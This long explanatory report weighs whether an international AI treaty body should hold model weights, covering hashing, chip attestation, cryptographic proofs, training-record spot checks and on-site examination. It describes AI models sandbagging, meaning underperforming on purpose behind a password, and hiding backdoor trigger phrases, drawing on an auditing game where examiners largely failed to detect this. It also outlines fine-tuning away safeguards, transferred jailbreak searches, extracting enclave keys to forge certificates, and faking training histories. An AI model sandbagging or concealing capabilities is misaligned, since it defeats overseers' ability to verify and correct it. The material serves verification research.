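# Whether an AI treaty body should ever take custody of model weights

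## What custody of model weights means and what a treaty body needs to find out

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. Developers of the most capable models therefore keep their weights secret, and their governments have their own reasons to want this secrecy. A treaty that limited what AI models may do would conflict with it, because somebody would have to check whether a particular model stayed within the limit while the party under suspicion held the model.

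A treaty body would do the checking. Lawyers sometimes use the term for a modest organisation. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new organisations in this field, gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, which mainly helps states carry out the treaty. A body that examined AI models would need technical staff, rights of access and a settled answer on whether it should ever take custody of weights. Custody here means control over a stored set of weights that lets the treaty body decide who uses or moves them.

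### Weights, checkpoints and hashes

A large language model is stored as files of numbers, along with a short program that combines those numbers with the user's text. Training adjusts the numbers gradually until the output is good enough for the developer's purposes, and they then stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further. Nobody can yet read the numbers the way a programmer reads source code, so an examiner who wants to know what a model can do mostly has to run it.

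Further training on a smaller set of examples, called fine-tuning, can change a model's behaviour cheaply. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on models whose developers publish the weights, describes how users can get around built-in safeguards this way. It also cites research in which well-meaning users weakened the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often failed to catch the change. A treaty body could itself fine-tune a model to remove its refusals and find out what it can do without them. But a model that passes an examination may also behave quite differently if someone fine-tunes it within days.

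Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes. A large project produces many checkpoints, and the model that the public uses is normally made by putting a late one through several more rounds of training. "The model" in a treaty dispute could mean any of these versions, and some draft treaties contain clauses on checkpoints.

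The parties can identify a file of weights by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of the same length for a file of any size, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even the last digit of one weight changes the whole hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to build a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over a hash today without revealing the model, and an examiner who receives a file next year can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same file.

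A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. If the developer rounds the weights to save memory, a common step before putting a model into service, the model behaves much as before but the hash no longer matches. A match is also of little use if the developer supplied the hash of the wrong model.

### Why copying changes the problem

Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium in a guarded store, and the same uranium cannot also be in a warhead. Model weights, however, can be copied for almost nothing, and the copy is identical and leaves the original in place. Reading a file leaves no mark on it, so detecting a copy depends on machine and network logs. In a treaty dispute, the party under suspicion may well run the machines and keep those logs. Once weights are public, there is no remedy, because, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, others can keep downloading and redistributing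 them indefinitely.

A treaty body that holds a set of model weights knows where that copy is, but custody alone gives it no information about any other copies.

One response is to watch the hardware instead of the files. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that AI chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors can count them. Inspectors can also check the registry of work each data centre says it has done, then calculate whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think even this would be difficult against a well-resourced state, partly because the state could spread the training over many small sites.

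Secret copies are harder to rule out than secret training runs, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it did. A number of unaccounted-for chips too small for a training run could be more than enough to run a copy. For models already in use, Scher and Thiergart see more promise in closely monitoring the data centre and making it secure enough that the weights can't leave. This only works if the security was in place before anyone copied the weights.

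### Holding, examining and reporting

A treaty would have to settle three easily confused questions separately: who holds the weights, what an examiner may do with them, and who learns the result.

A treaty body might store a model's weights but be allowed only to send the model queries and read its replies (black-box access). Or the developer might keep the weights and let visiting examiners read the model's internals (white-box access) or train it further (fine-tuning access). Those examiners would learn much more than a custodian limited to queries, even though the treaty body would not have custody of the weights.

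A treaty needs separate rules for disclosing what an examination finds. A full report on a model's biological-weapons capability would show a thief which model to steal and perhaps which prompts to use. Reporting only a yes or no would avoid that, but the accusing state would then have to take the examiners' word for it. A treaty could send the verdict to every party and the details to a few cleared officials, but the parties would then have to agree on who those officials are.

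Custody can be duplicate or exclusive. In duplicate custody, the treaty body receives a copy of the weights, and the developer keeps and continues to use its own. This preserves evidence and gives examiners a fixed object to study, but it leaves the model available to the developer and adds another place from which someone could steal the weights. In exclusive custody, the developer keeps no usable copy. This would take the model out of service if no other copy exists, but the treaty body cannot establish that by examining the copy it holds.

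Custody also does not always require moving the weights. The treaty body could seal them in place at the developer's or state's site, using seals, cameras or shared keys so that nobody can use or move them without its agreement. Sealing every known copy would amount to exclusive custody, but the same doubt about unknown copies would remain.

### Four arrangements

Ways of checking a model differ in how much the developer has to hand over. Attestation alone requires very little. The developer, or a chip in its data centre, issues a signed statement about a model, a program or the chip itself, and the treaty body checks the statement without examining the model. In an on-site review, the body's staff examine the model at the developer's premises and take nothing sensitive away.

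Remote examination relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs approved code on encrypted data and should keep the machine's operator from reading the code or the data. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the examiners run approved tests from elsewhere, and only the agreed results leave the enclave. Central deposit, in which a copy of the weights moves to a facility that the treaty body runs, is the only one of the four arrangements that gives the treaty body custody.

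### Seven findings

A finding is a conclusion about a model that the treaty body is prepared to state and defend. An arrangement can be good for one finding and useless for another, so it helps to number the findings.

1. **The model examined is the one the developer declared or deployed.** A hash can tie a file to an earlier declaration. Tying it to what users get is harder, since the same weights behave differently behind different instructions, filters and tools.
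2. **The model behaves in a certain way on agreed tests.** Examiners set known tasks and record the answers. The conclusion covers those tasks under those conditions.
3. **The model has a certain capability after serious elicitation.** Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, by prompting, tools or further training. A model that declines to discuss a pathogen may still have the knowledge.
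4. **The model has, or lacks, hidden objectives or concealment.** It might do badly on purpose when under test, or respond to a secret trigger phrase. The developer may have trained this in, or it may have arisen without anyone intending it.
5. **The developer trained the model in a certain way.** This covers the data, the amount of computing and any earlier model it started from. Finished weights carry no readable log of their history, so examiners need other evidence.
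6. **No undeclared copy or model exists elsewhere.** This is a claim about every other place where a copy or a second model could be, and no examination of the declared model can establish it.
7. **A later examiner can repeat the test.** That takes the same weights, test material and software. A developer that deletes or updates an old model can make repetition impossible without any bad intent.

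Scher and Thiergart divide the problem of evaluating another country's model into getting the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. Custody mostly affects whether the treaty body gets the right model and keeps it. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of evaluation was still at an early stage, and that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if engineers solved the security problems. Holding the weights doesn't improve a poor test for concealment, but it does let the treaty body test the model again when a better test appears, which is one argument for keeping a copy.

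Evidence about training and hidden copies has to come largely from outside the weights. The pair suggest re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that every party trusts, though they call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". They are more confident about whistleblower programmes and interviews, which have strong precedent and can test claims about development practices as well as models. Testimony from an engineer who remembers making a second copy may be more useful than any analysis of the files.

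### A running case

Suppose a developer in State A has a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up one terabyte. That fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail and crosses a ten-gigabit network link in under fifteen minutes. A single server with eight recent high-end AI chips has enough memory to hold the weights. State B alleges that the model exceeds a treaty limit on biological-weapons capability. State A denies this and will not accept any procedure that lets the weights reach State B.

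The allegation is about capability, so resolving it depends on finding 3, after the examiners have confirmed that they have the right model (finding 1). Agreed tests alone would settle little, because the developer could train the model to refuse every question about pathogens. The model would then pass, but anyone who later obtained the weights might fine-tune the refusals away.

Clearing State A also takes more evidence than proving a breach. The examiners can prove a breach by getting the model to give help beyond the limit and showing that the help is sound. If they fail to get such help, they can clear State A only by arguing that they pushed as hard as a capable adversary would and that the model was not holding back (finding 4). An innocent State A may therefore have more reason than a guilty one to want a deep examination.

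Training history (finding 5) matters less to the verdict, although examiners could use records of specialised virology data to decide where to test harder. The remaining two findings matter after the verdict. If the verdict is a breach, State A will probably contest it and want its own experts to repeat the test. If the treaty then requires State A to withdraw the model, State B will ask what happened to the other copies.

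### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of December 2026 no AI treaty body exists, so State B would have nowhere to take its complaint. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, wrote in July that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. At the national level, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina proposes that the UN set up a small evaluation unit and that the companies extend the same agreements to it. He concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing shows much interest in this, but adds that nuclear safeguards looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded.

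The national bodies are also limited. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian daily *Delo*, puts the American centre's annual budget at 15 million dollars and the British institute's at almost 90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. No US federal law obliges companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. China has no central AI safety body, and many of its best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models.

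According to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. An auditor that a company hires for itself may find real faults, but if it reported none, State B would have little reason to believe it.

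The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, now have a channel for talking about AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement of September 2026, which set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a line for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing test methods falls well short of letting the other side run the tests. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement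 from the talks contained this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing text is a political appeal. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Four days before Guterres spoke, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist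 regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

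## Attestation without outside examination

State A's least intrusive offer would be evidence the treaty body can check without examining the model. The developer could submit a hash of the weights, use chips that certify what they are running, prove a test result mathematically, or keep training records for spot checks. Each method would require State B to trust something different, and the spot checks need more access than they first appear to.

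### Committing to a model

The developer files a hash of its weights with the treaty body. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer can no longer substitute another model unnoticed. A hash filed in March is good evidence in a dispute that starts in June, but if the developer files one only after being accused, it may already have altered the model to hide a violation.

Only someone who has the whole file can check a hash of it. To avoid this limitation, developers can hash the file in pieces, then hash those hashes together in pairs until one value is left, and publish that value. Later they can reveal a single piece, along with the few hashes that link it to the published value, and anyone can confirm that the piece was in the original file.

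A commitment supports finding 1 (the right model), but only with respect to the file. It also helps with finding 7, because if someone kept the model, a later examiner can confirm that it is the one originally tested.

Matching a model to its registered hash fails whenever the developer changes the model, since fine-tuning the weights or rounding them produces a new hash. A treaty could require developers to register every version and state how they made it from the previous one. Rounding can follow a fixed recipe, so anyone with the original weights can repeat it and compare hashes, but fine-tuning is much harder to confirm. Both checks require either access to the weights or a more elaborate proof.

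### Certificates signed by the chip

A lodged hash also leaves open which file a data centre is actually running. Chips with a secure enclave can supply evidence of that. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, list Nvidia, Huawei and Google among the companies that have built or announced such features. Outside examiners can use enclaves to run their own tests remotely, but in the simplest case the developer runs everything and the treaty body only reads the certificate:

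1. The treaty body and the developer agree on a program, and the body records its hash.
2. The developer's chip hashes the program as it loads. This hash is the "measurement". The program then hashes the weights that it loads.
3. The treaty body sends a fresh random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old certificate.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the hash of the weights and the random number with a private key built into it.
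5. The treaty body checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares both hashes with the ones it expected.

Attestation produces a short certificate that a genuine chip ran a particular program with particular weights. It supports finding 1 more fully than a hash does, because it covers the model in use. If the agreed program runs a set of tests, the certificate can include the score (finding 2). Baker and colleagues would extend the idea to training, with chips certifying that particular code and data produced a model (finding 5). A limited, open-source version already exists. To stop a developer from deleting an unfavorable certificate, each chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued. The count would help a little with finding 6 (no undeclared copy or model), but only on machines that have the feature.

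All of this depends on trusting the chip and its maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the enclave technology in AMD's server processors, lists what a user has to trust: AMD itself, its firmware and the standard cryptographic methods. It also warns that "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Between the United States and China, the need to trust the maker is a serious obstacle, because one government may have power over the company whose certificate the other relies on. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart random samples of chips, scanning them layer by layer, and replacing the manufacturer's signing authority with keys the parties control. They describe several of these steps as technically ambitious.

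The chip also has to keep its key secret from the people who own it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) recounts that in 2025, researchers with physical access to machines extracted secrets from current enclaves in attacks named TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports recovering the root attestation secret of one generation of AMD server chips with software alone.

*TEE Anchor* points out that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, but the guards at State A's data centre work for State A or its developer. *AMD SEV-SNP* excludes physical attacks from the threats its design is meant to withstand, and trusts the company housing the machine not to attempt them. In a treaty dispute, that company is the party under suspicion, and it has plenty of time and perhaps a national laboratory to help. Anyone who extracts a working attestation key can sign false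 certificates that would pass the treaty body's check.

Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues recommend seals, cameras and surprise inspections, which could make tampering visible. These measures may well be worthwhile, but they bring outsiders back into the data centre to examine the hardware, though not the model.

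### Proving a test result

With a zero-knowledge proof, State B no longer has to trust the chip. The developer uses the committed weights, a prompt and the model's output to produce a file that anyone can check. The file proves that those weights give that output for that prompt, and reveals nothing else about the weights. Forging the proof would mean breaking the underlying cryptography, so owning the machine doesn't help a forger.

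The main difficulty is to check billions of multiplications without repeating them. Nearly all the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a sum of products:

c = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N

A method called sumcheck lets the developer prove such a sum in a few rounds. With N = 4,096, or 2¹², there are 12 rounds. In each one, the developer sends a short polynomial that summarises the remaining terms, the checker replies with a random number, and the number of terms halves. After the last round, the checker tests the one remaining claim about the committed numbers against the commitment. A developer that started with a false sum passes only if one of the random numbers is a value at which a false polynomial and the true one agree. Each polynomial here has degree 2, so there are at most two such values per round, and the chance of passing is at most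 24/q, where q is the number of possible random values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a q of about 2¹²⁴ for this part of the proof. In practice, the developer derives the random numbers by hashing its own messages, so the checker doesn't have to reply. For steps that aren't simple sums, the proof uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

Proofs of this kind work on whole numbers, while AI models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits can change with the hardware and batch size. Solberg therefore converts the model into an exact integer version and produces proofs about that version. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the integer version's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's 86.3% of the time. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge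 and arithmetic tests. The proof covers the model the public uses only if the developer serves the integer version.

The computational overhead has fallen quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tabulates reported figures for a range of systems and warns that differences in hardware, security level and input length make them hard to compare. The table includes a figure from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system built for audits.

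| System | Model size (parameters) | Reported speed on one chip | Hides the weights? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only | By design | Liang and colleagues |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which 16.15 billion work on each token | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes | Solberg |

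This account of Anthropic's FlashProve comes from Solberg, whose company MoonMath.ai built the rival system Sable. By default a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. Sable covers a whole reply, but it would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims to support an even larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Other methods reduce computation by checking less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds where zkLLM took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, each proof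 includes some of the weights, which State A would probably refuse to release.

Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A test of 1,000 such requests would cost about $64 and take a single chip just over a day. If cost and time grew in proportion to model size, the same test on State A's trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $2,000 and take about a month of chip time, which the developer could spread over many machines. Hiding the weights need not add much cost or time, since Solberg estimates that FlashProve takes about as long per working parameter, though on shorter passages. On these figures, expense is a poor reason for refusing to prove a test result.

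A developer that knows the questions in advance can train the model to pass. To deal with this, Liang and colleagues have the auditor choose the scoring method and acceptable range of scores, and the developer commit to the weights, before the auditor reveals the questions. The developer then runs the questions and returns the score with a proof. This is good support for finding 2, and the auditor never sees the weights. The evidence for the system itself is weaker, because Liang and colleagues timed its main operations and not a complete audit of a large model.

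But the developer sees the questions. This could be a problem for a biological-weapons test, because a good set of questions may be sensitive, and the treaty body can't reuse it on the same developer with much confidence. The score also has to come from a formula. Liang and colleagues' method can score the probability the model assigns to a given answer, or how readily it refuses. Judging whether a page of laboratory advice would work takes an expert, and the proof doesn't cover that judgment.

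A treaty body could go beyond a fixed test by sending the developer training examples meant to remove the model's refusals, then requiring it to fine-tune the model on them and prove every step. Xia and colleagues report that, for a low-compute form of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, proving a thousand steps would take a single chip almost three days. Doing this for State A's model would take much more compute, though perhaps not an unreasonable amount, and would give the treaty body some evidence on finding 3 (capability after serious elicitation) without access to the weights.

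### Spot checks on training records

Proving an entire training run is harder because the proof must cover a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update for every step, and a large run has a great many steps. Liang and colleagues call this impractical for large language models with current techniques. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network.

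Yonadav Shavit proposed a cheaper approach for treaties in 2023, building on earlier work in machine learning. The developer keeps its training code, its data and a series of checkpoints. A verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. If it is, the record of that segment is probably true. This bears on finding 5 (how the developer trained the model).

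A fairly small sample goes a long way. If 1% of the segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If 1% of the segments in a training run are false, a verifier that repeats 300 segments chosen at random will catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time. In a run of 10,000 segments, that is only 3% of the training. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. For 95% confidence, it is about three divided by that share, so if only 0.1% of the segments are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks. With 300, it would catch the developer only about a quarter of the time.

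Mathematics can't settle whether 95% is enough. According to an essay on the security website War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspection.

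The arithmetic also holds only if the verifier can detect a false segment by repeating it, and if false segments aren't too rare. Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could join the records of two genuine training runs, so that only the join is false. With one bad segment in 10,000, 300 checks would find it 3% of the time. Running tests that take little compute on every segment can help, for example by looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

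A developer might also arrange the data so that a false history reproduces correctly, or write "training" code that copies in weights prepared elsewhere. A random starting point and a random order for the data defeat many of these tricks. But random order doesn't fit training in which the model generates its own data. Baker and colleagues also note that researchers have tested the defences only on a limited scale. Even an honest developer's training run may not reproduce exactly, because the same code can give slightly different results on different chips. The verifier has to accept these small differences without leaving room to cheat.

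Spot checks are also hard to count as attestation alone, because someone other than the developer has to receive the code, data and checkpoints. If the developer did the re-running itself, State B would again be relying on the developer's word, and if the developer's chips certified the work, stolen keys would again be a problem. For State A's model, each checkpoint holds at least a terabyte of weights. Three hundred random checks would need 300 starting checkpoints, and those from late in the training may be nearly as capable as the finished model. State A would therefore hand over more than if it deposited one copy centrally, unless the re-running took place in a data centre that both sides had secured.

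Baker and colleagues describe a place where the verifier would supply and secure the chips, while the inspected party would control the outer room and check what left it. Nobody would have to take the checkpoints away, but they would still be on machines the developer doesn't own.

### The six layers proposed by Baker and colleagues

In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed collecting several kinds of evidence at once, since any one kind can fail. They described six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a cheat would have to get past all of them.

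| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | How ready it is, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and certify their own work | Some features are common, but severe security problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides sample the data passing between chips | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
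| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices, with spot checks of declared work | Could fit existing chips; technical problems remain, and the margin of error is significant |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Simple and ready to use, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and well precedented, but accomplices may lie successfully |
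| National intelligence | States use their own spies and surveillance | Well precedented, but hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think the three that rely on devices will probably be possible to circumvent until much more research is done. They found that most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Replacing insecure chips would also be slow and expensive. They calculate that four million Nvidia H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

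The later attack on AMD's root secret supports Baker and colleagues' caution about chips. Cryptographic proofs of a model's output, which are not among their six layers, have since become much faster. Solberg reports that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but unlike zkLLM it doesn't hide the weights. The layers that rely on people may weaken. OpenAI credited 287 of its own staff for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 people for Gemini, so there are many possible witnesses, but Baker and colleagues expect the number to fall if AI takes over more of the work.

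The six layers are also meant for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A stolen or hidden copy of State A's model would run on one server. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features or network taps might cover such small-scale use if the weights stayed encrypted and only monitored chips could decrypt them. Like a locked-down data centre, these protections have to be in place before any copying, so finding 6 still cannot be made for weights that already exist.

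Regular certificates have a drawback for an honest state too. The War on the Rocks essay argues that analysts could combine a series of summary reports with satellite images and hiring records to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's supply of computing is. A rival could also store the reports and learn more from them later, with better AI. State A might reasonably prefer one thorough examination to years of small disclosures.

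### Whether attestation could replace examination

Attestation could probably replace outside examination for some treaty rules. If a rule requires a developer to run an approved test before release, or to serve only a registered model, a sound certificate or proof shows whether the developer did so, and an examiner with the weights would add little. The same may be true of a limit on the computing used in training, if the treaty body can account for the chips.

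A limit on dangerous capability is different, because the test is only a proxy for what the parties care about. Baker and colleagues note that, in verification generally, showing that a model scores below some threshold doesn't show that the threshold addresses the danger. Suppose State A's developer commits to its weights, the treaty body then reveals 1,000 virology questions, and the model refuses every one. The developer returns a score of zero with a valid proof. State B knows for certain that this model refused those questions, but not why it refused them.

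A supporter of attestation could reply that the test was badly chosen and that the treaty body should demand a harder one, such as proven fine-tuning or a long program of varied attacks, written in advance and certified by the chip. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that writing tests fully in advance requires a difficult degree of foresight. If the fine-tuned model still gives poor answers, it may lack the virology knowledge, the training examples may have been the wrong ones, or the model may be holding back (finding 4). The score is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at how the model failed and choose the next attempt accordingly.

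## On-site review at the developer's premises

The treaty body could send its own staff to the developer's premises in State A to do this work. They would use the model there, see how it failed each question and decide what to try next, while the weights stayed where they were. The conclusions they could draw would depend largely on what the host let them do with the model.

### What each level of access can show

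Before 2024, developers who invited outsiders to test their secret models usually let them do little more than type prompts and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this black-box access was too little for a serious audit and described alternatives. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals, including the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt.

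Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access, but a host could easily allow one and refuse the other, so a treaty should cover them separately. Casper and colleagues also introduced the term "outside-the-box" access for the material around a model: its code, training data and documentation, and the developer's own test results.

Black-box access gives examiners nearly everything they need for finding 2 (behaviour on agreed tests). The same tests work on models of any internal design, and examiners see the answers a user would get. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system.

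A finite number of queries can reveal a fault in a model but can't prove that it has none. Suppose a developer has trained a model to give dangerous help only after a secret phrase of five words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible phrases, and an examiner trying a million per second would need about ten billion years to try them all. Querying a public service also tests the model together with the filters around it. If State A's service refuses a virology question, the refusal may come from a separate program that screens users' messages, and a thief who ran the weights would leave that program out.

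Examiners who can see inside the model can search much more efficiently. They can compute a gradient, which shows roughly how small changes to the input would raise or lower the chance of a given answer, and follow it towards a prompt that gets past the refusals. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a person typing in questions would be unlikely to find them. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, came from running such a search on an openly available model and trying the resulting prompts on the secret models.

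White-box access also allows examiners to use probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting information in a model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model flatters its users. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Queries alone can't supply this evidence that a fault is absent. In State A, examiners could probe for knowledge of pathogens that the model's answers don't show. The methods are still imperfect, though, and a probe may find nothing because it is poorly designed.

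Fine-tuning comes closest to what a thief would do, since developers usually teach refusals late in training, after the model has learned the information it is taught to withhold. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid such safety measures.

Access to material beyond the model itself, such as the developer's code and internal test results, mostly saves visitors time. Developers often spend weeks or months finding settings that work for fine-tuning a model, and visitors who can use the developer's code don't have to repeat that work. Internal test results show them what the developer has already tested.

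| Access | What it lets examiners do | Findings it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Set questions, try attacks by hand, read the replies | 2, with weak evidence on 3 |
| White-box | Hash the file, compute attacks, search the activations for knowledge or concealment | 1 and 2, with better evidence on 3 and 4 |
| Fine-tuning | Train away refusals or deliberate underperformance | 3, with some evidence on 4 |
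| Outside-the-box | Read code, data and internal test results | 5, with clues for the others |

### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

Before a visit, a developer could train a model to deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how much access examiners need to catch it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

One team prepared five models. Two, both built from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform in this way, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people, who knew nothing about how the first team had trained the models, had to identify the ones trained to underperform. An earlier blind game by Marks and colleagues, also from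 2025, did not include decoys like these three.

With 160 person-hours, queries and access to the activations, but no fine-tuning, the second team judged one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, they judged two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model. In a trial game with simpler models, queries alone mostly worked, though one of the two sandbagging models went undetected.

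Bringing out the hidden ability was easier than identifying which models were sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This is more encouraging for the dispute over State A's model than the scores suggest, because the examiners only have to report how well the model does after serious elicitation. They don't have to determine whether it was sandbagging before. State A might object that the examiners had taught the model the answers. That would be hard to believe after one worked example but might be true after ten thousand, so a treaty that allowed fine-tuning would have to limit the amount.

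The worked example also had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tasks didn't work, and neither did general training against refusals. If the same is true in biology, the examiners would have to bring a correct answer to a forbidden question into State A's data centre, because a harmless substitute wouldn't work.

Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of examiners are too few to give an error rate, and that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of a goal it acquired in training. They also note that their tests had clear right answers, whereas judging advice on laboratory work is more open-ended.

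### A visit in order

Before the visit, the two sides agree on its scope. The agreement has to list the exact question, the model versions, the levels of access, the number of examiners and days, the computing power, the staff the examiners may interview and the form of the verdict. A host that can't refuse a visit may still make it useless by haggling over these items. A treaty could prevent this with default terms that apply if the talks stall.

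On arrival, the examiners check that they have the right model. They run their own hashing program on the file and compare the result with the hash that the developer lodged before the dispute. They then compare the file with the model in use by sending the same prompts to the copy on site and to the public service. They should use ordinary customer accounts for the public service, so that the developer can't recognise their prompts. If the service returns the probability of each next word, they can compare those too, which is a much finer test than comparing the replies. Rounding and different chips cause small differences, so the two sides have to agree in advance how large a difference is acceptable. If State A uses the model only internally, there is no public service to test, and the examiners have to rely on the data centre's records or on certificates signed by its chips.

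When the examiners bring in their tests, the host will be suspicious of any device they carry. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recalls that in decades of arms-control talks the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it. Bringing only files may be easier. The host can read the program that runs the tests before it goes onto a machine, while the questions stay sealed until the examiners need them. Casper and colleagues mention an arrangement in which the developer gives auditors a mock version of the model and its data, which the examiners could use to write and debug their tests at home.

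The tests run on the host's machines, preferably ones the examiners have picked and seen disconnected from the network. State A's model can be queried on a single server, but fine-tuning all its weights takes around ten, because a common method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to keep track of the changes, or about 16 terabytes in total. Methods that train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged need much less memory, and may be enough to remove refusals.

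Both sides keep a log of every prompt, reply and setting, including the random numbers used to choose the model's words. Without those numbers, a later examiner who repeated the test would get different replies and couldn't tell whether the model had changed. If the test gets the model to give forbidden help, the log will contain that help and be dangerous. The two sides could lock the log on the premises in a safe that neither can open alone, and the examiners could take home only its hash.

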